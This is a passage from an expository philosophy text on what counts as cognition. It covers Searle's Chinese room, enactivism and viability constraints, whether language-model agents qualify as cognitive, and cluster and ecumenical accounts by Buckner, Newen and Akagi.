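Another reply, closer to embodied cognition, is that the computer might understand if engineers put it in a robot with a camera and wheels, because it could then connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle answers that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols, and that he would move the wheels without knowing it. If he is right, giving a computer a body made of sensors and motors wouldn't make it understand.

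The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn objected that Searle's argument has an implausible consequence. If surgeons replaced the cells of Searle's brain one by one with chips that had the same inputs and outputs, he would keep talking exactly as before, but on his view he might at some point stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept this, since he thinks there is more to what a cell does than its inputs and outputs, but he would then have to say what else matters.

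The thought experiment also depends on an intuition about a person following rules, which may not be reliable for a system as large as a language model. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) calculate how long a person would need to do GPT-3's work by hand. Summarizing an essay of 1,750 word fragments in 250 fragments would take about 2,000 × 175 billion = 350 trillion operations, or around 500 million years of full-time work at ten seconds per operation. This is a reason to distrust intuitions about what such a system could or couldn't understand, though it doesn't refute Searle.

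Searle compared a program that simulates thinking to one that simulates a rainstorm, which doesn't make anything wet. But a program that simulates addition does add. Much of the dispute is about whether understanding is more like rain or addition in this respect, and Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't settle this.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models in 2020. In their version, as van Duijn and colleagues describe it, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of one of the people using it. The octopus can make small talk, but it fails when the other person asks for help against a bear, because it has never encountered the things the words refer to.

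The textbook gives several replies. People also understand words such as "justice" and "prime number" largely through their relations to other words. They can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name, and a model trained on that community's writing might be able to refer to it too. An AI agent can also act. If it deletes a file and then can't open it, it gets some feedback from the world about what "delete" means, which the octopus never got. But this feedback usually reaches the model as text, and van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether acting changes how the model represents the words.

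### Having something at stake

Enactivists such as Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo give a different reason to doubt that computers are cognitive. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism exists only as long as it keeps producing and repairing itself, so it is always at risk of falling apart.
2. This makes some things good for it and others bad. Sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium can use it to keep going, but sugar is neither good nor bad for a stone.
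3. These standards are the organism's own. No designer or observer has to supply them.
4. Cognition is responding to things according to what they mean for oneself, by one's own standards.
5. A machine that does not maintain itself has no standards of its own, so it is not cognitive.

Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production alone doesn't explain how a system's situation can get worse for it while it is still intact, because a system that merely produces itself is either intact or destroyed. The organism must also have what Di Paolo calls "adaptivity", the ability to detect that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and do something about it.

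The argument has some force. A calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 is wrong by its users' standards, but the error is not bad for the calculator. Starvation is bad for an animal whether or not anyone observes it.

The fourth step is the weakest because its definition of cognition already contains the conclusion. Someone who defines cognition as information processing can agree that nothing matters to a calculator and still say it processes information. Enactivists therefore need to show that their definition explains more than the alternatives.

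Another problem is that some cognition has no effect on survival. Suppose an illness leaves Sara paralysed, and machines and nurses keep her alive. She passes the time by doing sums in her head. Her arithmetic is plainly cognition, but it does not affect whether she survives.

An enactivist can answer that Sara's cells still maintain themselves, or that people have standards beyond survival. Barandiaran and Almendros develop the second idea, and think a network of habits can sustain itself as a metabolism does and give rise to its own standards. For example, a philosopher who struggles to write a good paper is trying to preserve an identity as a philosopher, not to stay alive. This makes enactivism more plausible as an account of people but weakens the case that cognition requires life, because a machine with habits that sustained one another might have standards of its own without a metabolism.

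Barandiaran and Almendros apply three conditions for agency to language models:

- **Individuality.** An agent produces or at least sustains itself. A language model depends on people to build and run it.
- **Normativity.** An agent's own existence gives it standards. A model's training objective comes from its developers.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** An agent is the source of its interaction with the environment. A model waits for a prompt, though one that feeds its own output back into itself partly meets this condition.

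"Transforming Agency: On the Mode of Existence of Large Language Models" concludes that a language model is not an autonomous agent but a "library-that-talks". It acknowledges that language models could comfortably count as agents on the computational view of the mind.

Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is out of date. They wrote that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but van Duijn and colleagues describe agents that run the code they have written, check whether it fails and adjust what they do next, without a person guiding each step. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that people still decide what counts as failure. Their main point, that the model doesn't keep itself in existence, does not depend on how well it performs.

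### Bourgine and Stewart's definition

In 2004 Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed a definition in which a cognitive system still has something at stake but does not have to produce itself. By their definition, a system is cognitive if and only if "sensory inputs serve to trigger actions in a specific way", so as to satisfy a viability constraint. A viability constraint is a limit the system has to stay within, such as a range of body temperatures.

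Stewart had earlier defended the slogan "cognition = life", but this definition separates cognition from life. Bourgine and Stewart say that a system can be autopoietic or cognitive without being both, and they suggest that a system that is both is alive. A very simple cell that continually rebuilt its membrane without sensing anything would be autopoietic but not cognitive.

Some artificial systems clearly meet the definition. In the late 1940s W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, known as tortoises, that could return to a charging hutch when their batteries ran low. Suppose a tortoise needs 10 units of charge to get back to its hutch. If it turns round when it senses that it has 20 units left, its sensing triggers an action that keeps it going, so it meets the definition. If it turns round only at 8 units, it runs out of charge on the way and doesn't meet the definition.

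A thermostat is harder to classify. It senses the temperature and acts to keep the room within a certain range. If any such range can be a viability constraint, the thermostat is cognitive. If the constraint must concern the system's own continued existence, it isn't, because a cold room doesn't destroy the thermostat. The stricter reading fits the word "viability" better and still counts the tortoise as cognitive.

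Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, offer a way to measure how much a system's survival depends on its own actions. Let *V* be the system's distance from breakdown, and let *J*(π) be the total *V* it can expect over some period if it follows a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Agency is then the size of the change in *J* when the policy changes:

*A* = |∂*J*/∂π|

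In a simplified version with two policies, a bacterium might have *J* = 8 if it swims towards food and *J* = 3 if it swims at random. The difference is 5, so its choices matter a lot. A language model's files might have *J* = 10 whether the model answers well or badly, so the difference is 0.

But the result depends on the system's surroundings. If a company deletes models that give bad answers, a model's survival depends on what it does, so its agency rises even though nothing inside it has changed. Sara, meanwhile, would have very little agency on this measure.

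Solé and colleagues define cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, and they don't make agency a condition. They compare systems along several dimensions, including agency and the complexity of their computations. They place artificial systems high on computation but low on agency, because people set these systems' goals and can copy, pause or restart them without loss. These placements are the researchers' judgments of how systems compare, not measurements.

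The same paper describes robots controlled by living neurons grown in a dish. These robots are a hard case for the claim that cognition requires life, because the neurons are alive but the robot's body is not, and the experimenters have to keep the cells alive. An enactivist would presumably require the whole system to maintain itself, which it doesn't, so containing living tissue is not enough to meet the enactivist condition.

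### "Just" a predictor

Many people dismiss the idea of cognition in language models because, they say, the models are "just" predicting the next word or are "just" machines. Several philosophers and psychologists criticised this reasoning in 2025.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, compare calling language models "just next-token predictors" to calling humans "just next-child producers". Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it produced brains that can do much else. A simple training objective can likewise produce a complicated system. Developers also train models in other ways after the prediction stage, such as by rewarding correct solutions. Someone can dismiss a model as "just a machine" by defining cognition as something only humans have, but researchers would have learned less about animals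 if they had insisted on that definition.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, point out that calling something "just" what it is made of assumes, without argument, that it is nothing more. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is only that and has no value.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that a mechanical explanation of behaviour rules out a mental one only if the two compete and the mechanical one is better. Often they don't compete. Neurons explain why a person's hand moves, and so does the person's wish for a drink. Likewise, predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is …" can itself be a reasoning task.

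Grzankowski and colleagues think the two explanations can compete in other cases. Developers train language models on many human descriptions of experiences, which may fully explain why a model can describe experiences as if it had them. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore recommend caution about attributing consciousness to language models, but they think it is reasonable to attribute states such as beliefs and knowledge to them unless there is evidence against it.

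These criticisms show that an argument against cognition in language models is bad, but they don't establish that language models are cognitive. Hussain and colleagues say explicitly that they don't argue for that conclusion, and they set aside arguments such as Searle's as serious objections of a different kind.

Cappelen and Dever make a positive case that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", a thesis quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026). They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. Answering a question normally involves understanding it, having beliefs about the subject and aiming to reply, so they conclude that ChatGPT probably does these things too. Critics must then show that it lacks something essential.

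One possible objection to attributing cognition to ChatGPT is that it has no body. Cappelen and Dever reply that being told something is a way of encountering facts. In their example, a user tells ChatGPT that a bag contains 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. ChatGPT's confidence that a marble drawn at random is red is 99.9%, and it falls to 0% when the user adds that the marble is small. Critics may object that ChatGPT has only the user's word about the marbles. Cappelen and Dever answer that people also depend on intermediaries, their sense organs, and that someone can check one piece of testimony against another.

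This is a good answer to the claim that a language model has no contact with the world, but it doesn't answer the enactivists, who would say that the colour of the marble makes no difference to ChatGPT. The positive argument also starts from the premise that ChatGPT answers questions. A sceptic may say that it does so only in the sense in which a calculator does, and then the rest of the argument doesn't follow.

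Voudouris and colleagues would rather test particular abilities, using lessons from research on animals. Dogs once seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects because the container that experimenters used to move the reward distracted them. Some language models did badly at adding large numbers partly because they received the digits in awkward groups. Researchers can also credit an animal or a system with an ability it lacks. Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic, was picking up unconscious cues from his owner. Some image-recognition systems relied on superficial patterns and failed when researchers made changes too small for people to notice.

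This approach can establish what a system can do and sometimes how it does it, but it won't persuade someone who thinks cognition requires life.

### One agent, five criteria

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) criticises both people who call language models "just autocomplete" and people who call them "protominds". Lin distinguishes a model's training objective from the behaviour of the finished product, and competence at a task from agency. Both distinctions help when applying definitions of cognition to a current system.

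Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", a program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out its actions and returns the results. Suppose a shop asks such an agent to find out why its website charges some customers twice. The agent reads and runs the code, finds the fault, changes a line and runs the code again to check the fix. It then saves a note for the next time it works on the site.

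| Criterion | Does the agent meet it? | Status of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Broad information processing, not limited to animals | Yes: it takes in, stores and uses information | Clear |
| Underived content | Perhaps, in some internal states | Disputed |
| Model use, as Webb defines it | Probably in some tasks, but not in all | Dependent on evidence |
| Viability constraint (Bourgine and Stewart) | Only if a limit set by other people counts | Disputed |
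| Autopoiesis | No: it does not produce its own parts | Clear |

Philosophers dispute whether the system has underived content because they disagree about where content comes from. The words in the saved note, like those in Otto's notebook, have their meaning by convention, but the model's internal states may have content that doesn't depend on convention. The best-known evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Van Duijn and colleagues report that its internal states encoded the positions of the pieces. When experimenters altered those states, the model predicted moves that were legal for the board position the altered states encoded.

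Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the information is in a form the system can use, using it enables reliable behaviour, and the state helps to cause that behaviour. The states in Othello-GPT seem to meet all four. On Dretske's theory, training might also give such a state the function of indicating where the pieces are, and so give it content of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros instead think that a language model's content derives from the people who wrote its training texts. More experiments on the model would not by themselves settle whether its content is its own or derived.

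Experiments could settle whether an agent uses a model of its situation, but the existing results are mixed. A system can predict well without a coherent model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a system trained on taxi rides in Manhattan that predicted the next turn almost perfectly but did much worse when researchers introduced detours. The street map the researchers reconstructed from its predictions contained impossible streets.

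A version of Webb's rat experiment would be more direct. The experimenter could let the agent use a command many times to save its work, then show it in a separate task that the command now deletes files. An agent that looks ahead should avoid the command as soon as it returns to the first task, while one that relies on habit would use it again. If the agent also wrote down a map or a simulation and consulted it, researchers would have to decide whether to test the language model alone or the whole system.

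Whether the agent meets the viability constraint depends on which limits count. Suppose the harness stops the agent once it has spent $10, and the agent chooses cheaper steps as its money runs out. This seems much like the tortoise returning to its hutch. But a tortoise that runs out of charge stops working altogether, whereas the shop can restart the agent with another $10. The agent probably doesn't meet the constraint if the limit must be on the system's own existence, but it does if any limit on its operation counts.

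Current AI agents are clearly not autopoietic, because people and other machines make their chips, supply their electricity and replace whatever breaks. An agent that rewrote its own harness, the software that runs the model and connects it to tools, would still depend on them. Only a very different machine would qualify, such as a group of robots that gathered raw materials, made their own parts and kept themselves running. If engineers ever built one, enactivists would have to decide whether it was alive, or whether cognition requires self-maintenance rather than life.

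## Can cognition be characterised without strict conditions?

Philosophers can characterise cognition without stating conditions that every cognitive process must meet. They can list properties that tend to occur together in cognitive processes, compare other processes with a clear example of cognition to see how closely they resemble it, or give a formula whose terms researchers can interpret differently.

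The main reason to characterise cognition without strict conditions is that scientists call very different abilities cognitive, including remembering a party, finding a new route home, counting, imitating someone and understanding a sentence, and there may be no single feature that all of these share and everything else lacks. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought the same of games. Some games have winners, some need skill and some depend on luck, but the word "game" is still useful because games resemble one another in many overlapping ways. However, any two things are alike in some respect, so an account of cognition has to specify which resemblances matter.

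### Eight properties and the tests behind them

Buckner's *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* (2015) uses a theory of natural kinds associated with the philosopher Richard Boyd. On this theory, members of a natural kind tend to share many scientifically interesting properties because at least one mechanism causes those properties to occur together. As in other cluster accounts, a member can lack some of the properties.

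To find the properties of cognition, Buckner looked at how comparative psychologists, who study the abilities of different species, rule out simpler explanations of behaviour such as reflexes and basic associative learning. With each type of test, they look for a particular kind of flexibility.

| Property | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to context | Vervet monkeys that hear the alarm call for an eagle run out of the tree if they are in the treetops, but hide deeper if they are in the bushes |
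| Speed on new problems | Monkeys that have solved many problems of the form "which of these two objects brings a reward?" learn each new one faster |
| Forming classes | Pigeons trained on several different triangles respond much less to shapes that look similar but are not triangles |
| Abstract learning | Pigeons trained to tell sets of identical icons from sets with an odd one out can still do it with new icons |
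| Combining senses | Horses look for longer if they see one familiar horse led away and then hear the call of another |
| Inhibition | An animal learns which of two choices brings a reward, and has to switch when the experimenter reverses the rewards |
| Ordering along a scale | An animal learns that A beats B, B beats C and so on, and then has to choose between B and D |
| Forming expectations | Rooks look for longer at a picture of an object floating above a platform than at one of it resting there |

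None of these properties is strictly required, and one or two are not enough. Animals that fall ill after eating something can learn very quickly to avoid its taste. But this learning works only for a narrow range of cues, and the animal can't quickly suppress the reaction, so Buckner does not count it as cognition. Akagi objects that this result is worrying for the broad sense of "cognition". Buckner has a partial answer, because he offers his account only for the dispute over cognition and association in animals.

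### One experiment and the whole list

The test of ordering shows how the list works. Suppose an experimenter trains a rat with five scents, A to E. The rat gets equal practice with four pairs (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E) and always finds food under the scent with the earlier letter. The experimenter then offers B and D, a pair the rat has never met.

B and D were each the right choice in one of their two pairs (B over C but not over A, and D over E but not over C). A rat that had learned only how often each scent was right would therefore have no preference between them, whereas a rat that had put the scents in order should choose B.

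Choosing B is evidence of ordering. It may also show some sensitivity to context, since B is right next to C and wrong next to A. For the other six properties, the experimenter would have to extend the test:

- Teach the rat further series with new scents, to see whether it learns each one faster and has grasped something abstract about ordered series.
- Replace each scent with a group of related scents, to see whether the rat treats each group as a class.
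- Use sounds for some of the items, to see whether it can combine two senses in one series.
- Reverse the whole order, to see how soon it stops making its old choices.
- Leave out the food after a correct choice, to see whether it keeps searching as if it had expected some.

If the rat passed most of these tests but failed one or two, Buckner would still have good reason to call the process cognitive.

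A simpler explanation for choosing B is that it may have gained some of A's value. B often appeared beside A, which always brought food, while D often appeared beside E, which never did. Michael Frank and colleagues built a computer model that works roughly this way and presented it as an alternative to the idea that rats make inferences. Buckner replies that value can spread in the model only because its network, which imitates the anatomy around the hippocampus, stores combinations of items. He argues that a network that can do this should also support many of the other properties. He therefore treats the model as a more detailed description of a cognitive process, not as an alternative to a cognitive explanation.

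If this reply is right, rats that choose B should also do well on many of the other tests, and researchers can check whether they do. If the rats generally did badly, it would be hard to maintain that the model describes cognition.

### What would hold the properties together

A sceptic could say that the list is an accident of history, and psychologists grouped these abilities together because the behaviourists of about 1970 could not explain any of them. To answer this, Buckner has to show that the properties occur together and that something causes them to.

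His model is the category of metals. Most metals conduct heat and electricity well and are solid, shiny and dense at room temperature. They share these properties because metal atoms form a lattice in which the outer electrons can move freely. Differences in the outer electrons also explain why some metals conduct better than others and why mercury is a liquid.

Limited evidence supports a similar cluster in cognition. Buckner cites a review that found correlations among tool use, innovation, imitation, fast learning and success at reversals across many species of birds and mammals. If these abilities were unrelated and competed for the same resources, species good at one should often be bad at another, but such trade-offs seem rare. However, only fast learning and success at reversals correspond directly to properties on Buckner's list. Most research groups specialise in one or two kinds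 of test, so there is little direct evidence about whether all eight properties go together.

Nor does anyone know what the mechanism is. One candidate is the medial temporal lobe, a region of the mammalian brain that includes the hippocampus and seems to specialise in recording how things are related, such as which came first. Damage to it impairs many of the abilities on the list. But Buckner reports that hippocampal size predicts only 11.5% of the variation in cognitive ability, far less than measures that include the whole cortex do. This suggests a second candidate, a pattern of connections that many networks across the brain might share. Buckner thinks both could be right, because networks elsewhere may need the medial temporal lobe to set them up.

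On Buckner's view, the medial temporal lobe helps to form new cognitive skills but is not needed to use them later. This would fit the case of H.M., a patient with severe damage to the region, who had great difficulty acquiring new cognitive skills but still enjoyed crosswords and conversation. If Buckner is right, cognition can't simply be activity in the medial temporal lobe.

Akagi likens Buckner's account to a field guide, which helps people recognise a bird by its usual markings, although those markings don't make it a member of its species. If researchers discovered a mechanism behind the eight properties, they could check whether any given process used it instead of relying on the list. Buckner may therefore have given up strict conditions for behaviour while leaving open a fairly strict condition for the mechanism that produces it.

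### Starting from an example

In 2017 the philosopher Albert Newen proposed to characterise cognition by example. He set out criteria for a central case of cognition and argued that a "comparator", a mechanism that compares predictions with sensory feedback, meets them. For example, when a person reaches for a cup, the brain uses a copy of its command to the muscles to predict how the movement will look and feel. If the hand should have moved 10 centimetres but sensory feedback shows that it has moved only 8, the brain can use the difference to correct the movement.

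Crickets are a borderline case. A male cricket's song is loud enough to interfere with his own hearing. Each time he chirps, a nerve cell carries a copy of the command to chirp to his hearing system and dampens its response. This resembles a comparator because the copy helps him deal with the effects of his own action. But the cell only dampens the response and doesn't compare a detailed prediction with what he hears.

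Newen adds that, in such cases, it is not useful to call a mechanism cognitive if it explains only very rigid behaviour and has no role in anything more flexible. If the dampening only protects the cricket's hearing, it is probably not cognitive. The case for calling it cognitive would be stronger if it also helped the cricket choose between different responses to a rival singing nearby.

Newen left open whether the processes that resemble his example, reaching for a cup, form a natural kind, a cluster of properties or only a convention that scientists currently find useful. Mental arithmetic is a clear case of cognition, but it need not involve any movement, so it doesn't look much like reaching for a cup. Someone who wanted to count it as cognition because of its similarity to an example would need either further examples or a fairly broad idea of similarity.

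### Showing disputes as disputes

Akagi instead proposes that a good account of cognition should reproduce where scientists agree and disagree about what is cognitive. They agree that recognising a face is cognitive and that a rock warming in the sun is not, but they disagree about plants, bacteria and notebooks. Akagi calls an account that reproduces this pattern "ecumenical".

One of his reasons is that nobody can test a definition of cognition against the disputed cases. Chemists could check whether water is H₂O by examining samples that everyone agreed were water. There is no such agreement about Otto's notebook, so a definition that includes or excludes it is partly a prediction about the results of future research.

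A definition of this kind can also mislead readers. A student who reads that cognition requires underived content cannot tell that many researchers reject this requirement. In Akagi's view, the disputes are also partly a result of progress. Scientists started to take questions about plants and tools seriously because evidence had weakened the old contrast between thought and simpler processes. Readers do not learn about this change from a definition that leaves out the disputes.

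Akagi wants to explain why researchers can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to call cognition, as two people can agree exactly how much cloud there is but disagree about whether the day is cloudy. Saying that "cognition" is vague, like "cloudy", isn't enough to explain this. Researchers also can't be ranked from strict to generous, because one may count notebooks but not plants as cognitive, while another does the opposite. Akagi also denies that "cognition" is ambiguous, like "bank". If it were, researchers would be talking about different things and would not really disagree, yet they often use the same methods and believe they disagree.

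### The sensitive management of an agent's behaviour

*Cognition as the sensitive management of an agent's behavior* (Akagi, 2021) later offered an account meant to pass this test. On this account, a process is cognitive if and only if it is part of a mechanism that belongs to an agent, is sensitive to the agent's circumstances and manages the agent's behaviour.

This has the form of a strict definition, but people can interpret some of its terms differently. Akagi illustrates this with a simple definition of bravery, on which an action is brave if and only if it is admirable and dangerous for the person who does it. Marilyn, an older woman, goes skydiving. Her friend Chandana admires this, so by the definition she should call it brave. Marilyn's son Kasson thinks it irresponsible, so he should not. The definition fits both judgments and shows that they disagree about what is admirable, not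 about the danger.

The formula for cognition works in the same way:

- An *agent* is whatever the mechanism belongs to. Most researchers agree that a cognitive process has to belong to someone or something, but not on what can own one.
- A mechanism is *sensitive* if its state reliably depends on the agent's circumstances, meaning facts that bear on the agent's goals. When someone meets a friend called Sanna, a face-recognition mechanism goes into a different state from the one it would be in if the friend were Christy.
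- It *manages* behaviour if what the agent does in those circumstances depends on it. Because of the mechanism, the person says "Hi, Sanna" and not "Hi, Christy". A random muscle spasm is not managed in this sense.
- *Behaviour* is something the whole agent does, such as walking. Pumping blood and healing a wound do not count. This seems to exclude the control of blood sugar, which some definitions based on information processing let in.

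Akagi uses "mechanism" very loosely, to mean whatever a good explanation in cognitive science describes. He also considers only what a mechanism does when it is working normally. Sara's mental arithmetic could therefore still be cognitive even though she is paralysed, because the mechanisms behind it would normally affect what a person does.

Three of the terms are open to interpretation, and Akagi gives three sample readings of each:

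| Term | First reading | Second reading | Third reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to an agent | It is part of a living organism's body | It reliably helps a living organism to reach its goals | It reliably helps anything with goals, perhaps a robot or a ship with its crew |
| Sensitive | It represents the circumstances with underived content | It represents them, even if the content is derived | It transforms information about them |
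| Behaviour | Visible movement of the body | Also growth or turning in response to a stimulus, as in plants | Visible movement, or movement steered by a stimulus at any scale, as in bacteria |

These readings give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Otto's notebook is not part of his body, so it fails on the first reading of "agent", and its content is derived, so it fails on the first reading of "sensitive". It passes on the other two readings of each term. Otto's walk to the museum is behaviour on all three readings of "behaviour", so his notebook is part of a cognitive mechanism on 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. The number means little, because nobody has shown that the readings are equally plausible, but the calculation shows that the two sides disagree over how to read "agent" and "sensitive".

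Akagi mentions a plant, *Lavatera cretica*, that keeps orienting towards the sun after several days without exposure to it. This counts as behaviour only on the second reading, while bacteria swimming along the Earth's magnetic field count as behaving only on the third. A researcher can therefore count either case as behaviour without counting the other. Every combination of readings excludes the rock, because it has no goals and so no circumstances in Akagi's sense.

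### Is too much left undecided?

Buckner does not say how many of the eight properties a process needs to count as cognitive. He expects the underlying mechanism to settle many classifications, and suggests that octopuses and insects may remain understandable borderline cases, as mercury does among metals. The comparison is not quite right, because chemists know the mechanism that makes something a metal and so have no doubt that mercury is one. Nobody yet knows the mechanism for cognition, so two researchers could agree on every test result for an octopus and still disagree about whether its learning is cognitive.

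Newen's approach has a similar gap because he leaves researchers to judge when a resemblance is close enough. His requirement of flexibility helps, but flexibility also comes in degrees.

For Akagi, a large grey area is a merit if scientists really disagree that much. But it is hard to decide whose disagreement counts. He allows any reading that reflects a scientifically respectable way of thinking, such as one that cognitive scientists have used in published work. This may allow a great many readings. Facchin's *Why can't we say what cognition is* mentions a 2022 paper according to which even some planetary processes might be cognitive. If one such paper is enough to make a case controversial, the grey area will grow whenever someone publishes a bold claim. Otherwise, Akagi needs to say how much support a view must have.

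The loosest readings may also include a thermostat. Akagi counts anything as an agent if we can usefully explain its actions by giving it goals, an idea he takes from Daniel Dennett. People can easily describe a thermostat as wanting to keep the room warm. Akagi could answer that a switch is not a body and that closing it is not behaviour, but he would need to explain why the robot Herbert's movements are different.

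### Do the examples favour humans?

Anyone who starts from familiar examples of cognition may mistake familiar features for essential ones. Lyon and Keijzer's *The Human Stain* compares starting from human cognition to staining a sample for a microscope. Just as a stain makes certain structures stand out, this starting point draws attention to certain features of cognition at the expense of others.

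People may have to start from the human case when they learn about minds. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, a summary of part of her book *Pieces of Mind*, Figdor argues that this would not make humans the standard for which other things really have mental abilities. She points out that we already accept this for perception. Bats, for example, hear sounds too high for people, but nobody concludes that bats don't really hear.

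This is a problem for Buckner, whose tests come mostly from research on mammals and birds. He considers the objection and replies that the mechanism may be widespread. Birds have a hippocampus that shares an evolutionary origin with the mammalian one, and a recognisable form of it goes back to fish. Researchers have also compared parts of octopus and bee brains to the medial temporal lobe. He adds that brains are special only in how they work, so an artificial system with sufficiently flexible representations could qualify.

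Buckner's reply answers the concern about brains better than the concern about tests. Psychologists designed many of the tests to look for abilities they knew humans had, such as putting things in order. An organism with a very different way of life might be flexible in ways that nobody has thought to test. Buckner allows researchers to revise the list, but they can add only properties they think to look for.

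Newen's comparator is a less human-centred example than reasoning, since many animals predict the effects of their own movements and engineers build similar predictions into robot arms. But it is biased towards things that move. Akagi's account reflects scientists' own biases, so if all scientists wrongly dismissed some organism, an accurate ecumenical account would class it as non-cognitive, like the rock.

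Besides questioning the human standard, Figdor defends what she calls Literalism, the view that psychological words scientists now use for unfamiliar organisms can be literally true of them, and that we are only now discovering how widely these words apply. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, objects that the analogies with human beings are too weak to support this and that she has not ruled out a promising alternative. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor says the strongest rival is the view that such words have a separate technical meaning when scientists use them this way. She argues that its supporters have to say where one meaning ends and the other begins without assuming the answer. They could accept that challenge and still agree with her that humans are not the standard.

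### Can a neutral account guide research?

Akagi admits that his approach will not directly settle whether plants or notebooks are cognitive, and he does not want other philosophers to stop arguing about it. He thinks a neutral account has other uses. Students often wonder why a field called cognitive science studies dreams and the dances of bees, and a short formula could help them understand. A neutral account would also let philosophers appeal to what scientists mean by "cognition" without relying on one side's theory.

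Akagi's formula may also help resolve the disputes indirectly, by showing what the two sides disagree about. Much of the argument over plants and bacteria has been about representation, but the formula suggests that it also depends on what counts as behaviour, a question on which Akagi found little published discussion. A botanist and a psychologist could agree that a plant stores information about the sun but disagree about whether turning a leaf is something the plant does. More experiments on the plant's memory would not settle that disagreement.

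Buckner's account gives experimenters more direct guidance, because it specifies which further tests to run on an animal that has passed one test. This guidance depends on the disputed view that some learning is not cognitive. Someone who thinks that all learning is cognition would still want to know what the rat had learned about the five scents, but would not need the other tests to decide whether its learning was cognitive.

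## Does cognitive science need a definition of cognition?

Cognitive scientists do most of their work without a definition of cognition, because they usually study something more specific, such as memory or decision-making. Some philosophers think the field should have one. Akagi quotes Jesse Prinz, who found it "scandalous" that cognitive science had not settled on a definition, and Adams and Garrison, who found it "embarrassing to say the least". Embarrassment is a weak reason to want a definition, but people also hope that one would settle practical questions about research.

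### What a definition might settle

Facchin, who doubts that anyone can supply a definition at present, lists three questions that people want one to answer:

- **Which systems should cognitive scientists study?** When researchers concentrated on language and games such as checkers, few things besides people and some computers seemed relevant. If the central examples are instead ways of linking sensing to movement, plants and bacteria may be relevant too.
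- **Which research traditions should they pursue?** Some researchers treat cognition as the manipulation of symbols. Others treat it as activity in networks of simple units, as a changing pattern across brain, body and surroundings, or as a kind of statistical prediction.
- **Which disciplines should take part?** It takes time and money to get microbiologists and psychologists to share methods and results, and the effort may be wasted if microbes have nothing to do with cognition.

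Akagi adds that public funding is limited, so money spent on misguided research cannot go to better work. He reasons that if plants have no cognition, nobody should fund research on plant cognition.

A funder doesn't need a settled definition of cognition to decide which experiments to support. If it is considering another attempt to condition pea seedlings, it needs to know whether the experiment could detect learning. If peas did learn, botanists and psychologists would both want to know, whatever they called it. A funder whose programme covers only "cognition" does have to draw a line, but it can stipulate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that stipulating a definition of life as "carbon-based reproducing entities" would rule out silicon-based life without convincing anyone who disagreed, but a funder doesn't have to convince anyone that its definition is the true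 one.

Facchin reports a different worry from Adams and Aizawa. They think that without a mark of the cognitive, researchers can recognise cognition only by its typical results, and will credit it to systems that get those results in some other way. This is a real risk, and their machine that looks up every reply in a list is a good example. But researchers can reduce the risk by studying how a particular system works. Webb's maze test distinguishes a rat that looks ahead from one that acts out of habit, whichever of them one calls cognitive.

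### The comparison with life

Allen (2017), in *On (not) defining cognition*, argues that cognitive scientists should be no more embarrassed about lacking a definition of cognition than biologists are about lacking an agreed definition of life. According to *The Meaning of ‘Life’* (2025), there is little or no agreement even on which things a definition of life should cover. Biologists nevertheless study viruses, a borderline case, with many of the methods they use on cells. "Fish" is hard to define too. Some fish lack scales, some bear live young, and the group leaves out the land animals that descended from fish. People who study fish manage without a definition that covers all this variety.

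Allen's "relaxed pluralism" allows researchers to apply "cognition" to new cases, and to disagree about which ones, as long as their models explain something about those cases. For example, a swarm of honeybees has to choose one nest site out of several. Bees that support one site inhibit those that support another, much as competing groups of neurons inhibit each other in models of decisions in the brain. This comparison helps explain how a swarm reaches a decision, and researchers could make it without first establishing that a swarm has cognition.

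The same is true of an experiment on bacteria that Allen describes. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland tested whether bacteria steer by detecting changes in chemical concentration over time. They suddenly raised the concentration of an attractive chemical everywhere at once, so that no direction was better than any other. The bacteria stopped tumbling and swam off in whatever direction they had been facing, as the hypothesis predicts. Macnab and Koshland put "memory" in quotation marks. By 2008 other biologists were writing about memory in bacteria without the quotation marks, but dropping them made no difference to the result.

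One might object that people would then argue about memory instead of cognition, for example about whether Otto's notebook contains memories. Allen accepts this but thinks it would be progress if they asked whether the same tested models of memory explain both Otto and Inga. Adams and Aizawa had already done something like this, without relying on a definition of cognition, when they pointed out that notebooks don't show the patterns found in human recall.

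Machery (2012), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, gives a reason to expect that biologists will never agree on one definition. A definition of life must capture either the everyday concept or a scientific one. Machery thinks no definition can capture the everyday concept, because everyday concepts do not seem to consist of necessary and sufficient conditions. For instance, if people understood "murder" as "kill" plus some further conditions, they should take longer to process "murder" than "kill", but experiments found no difference.

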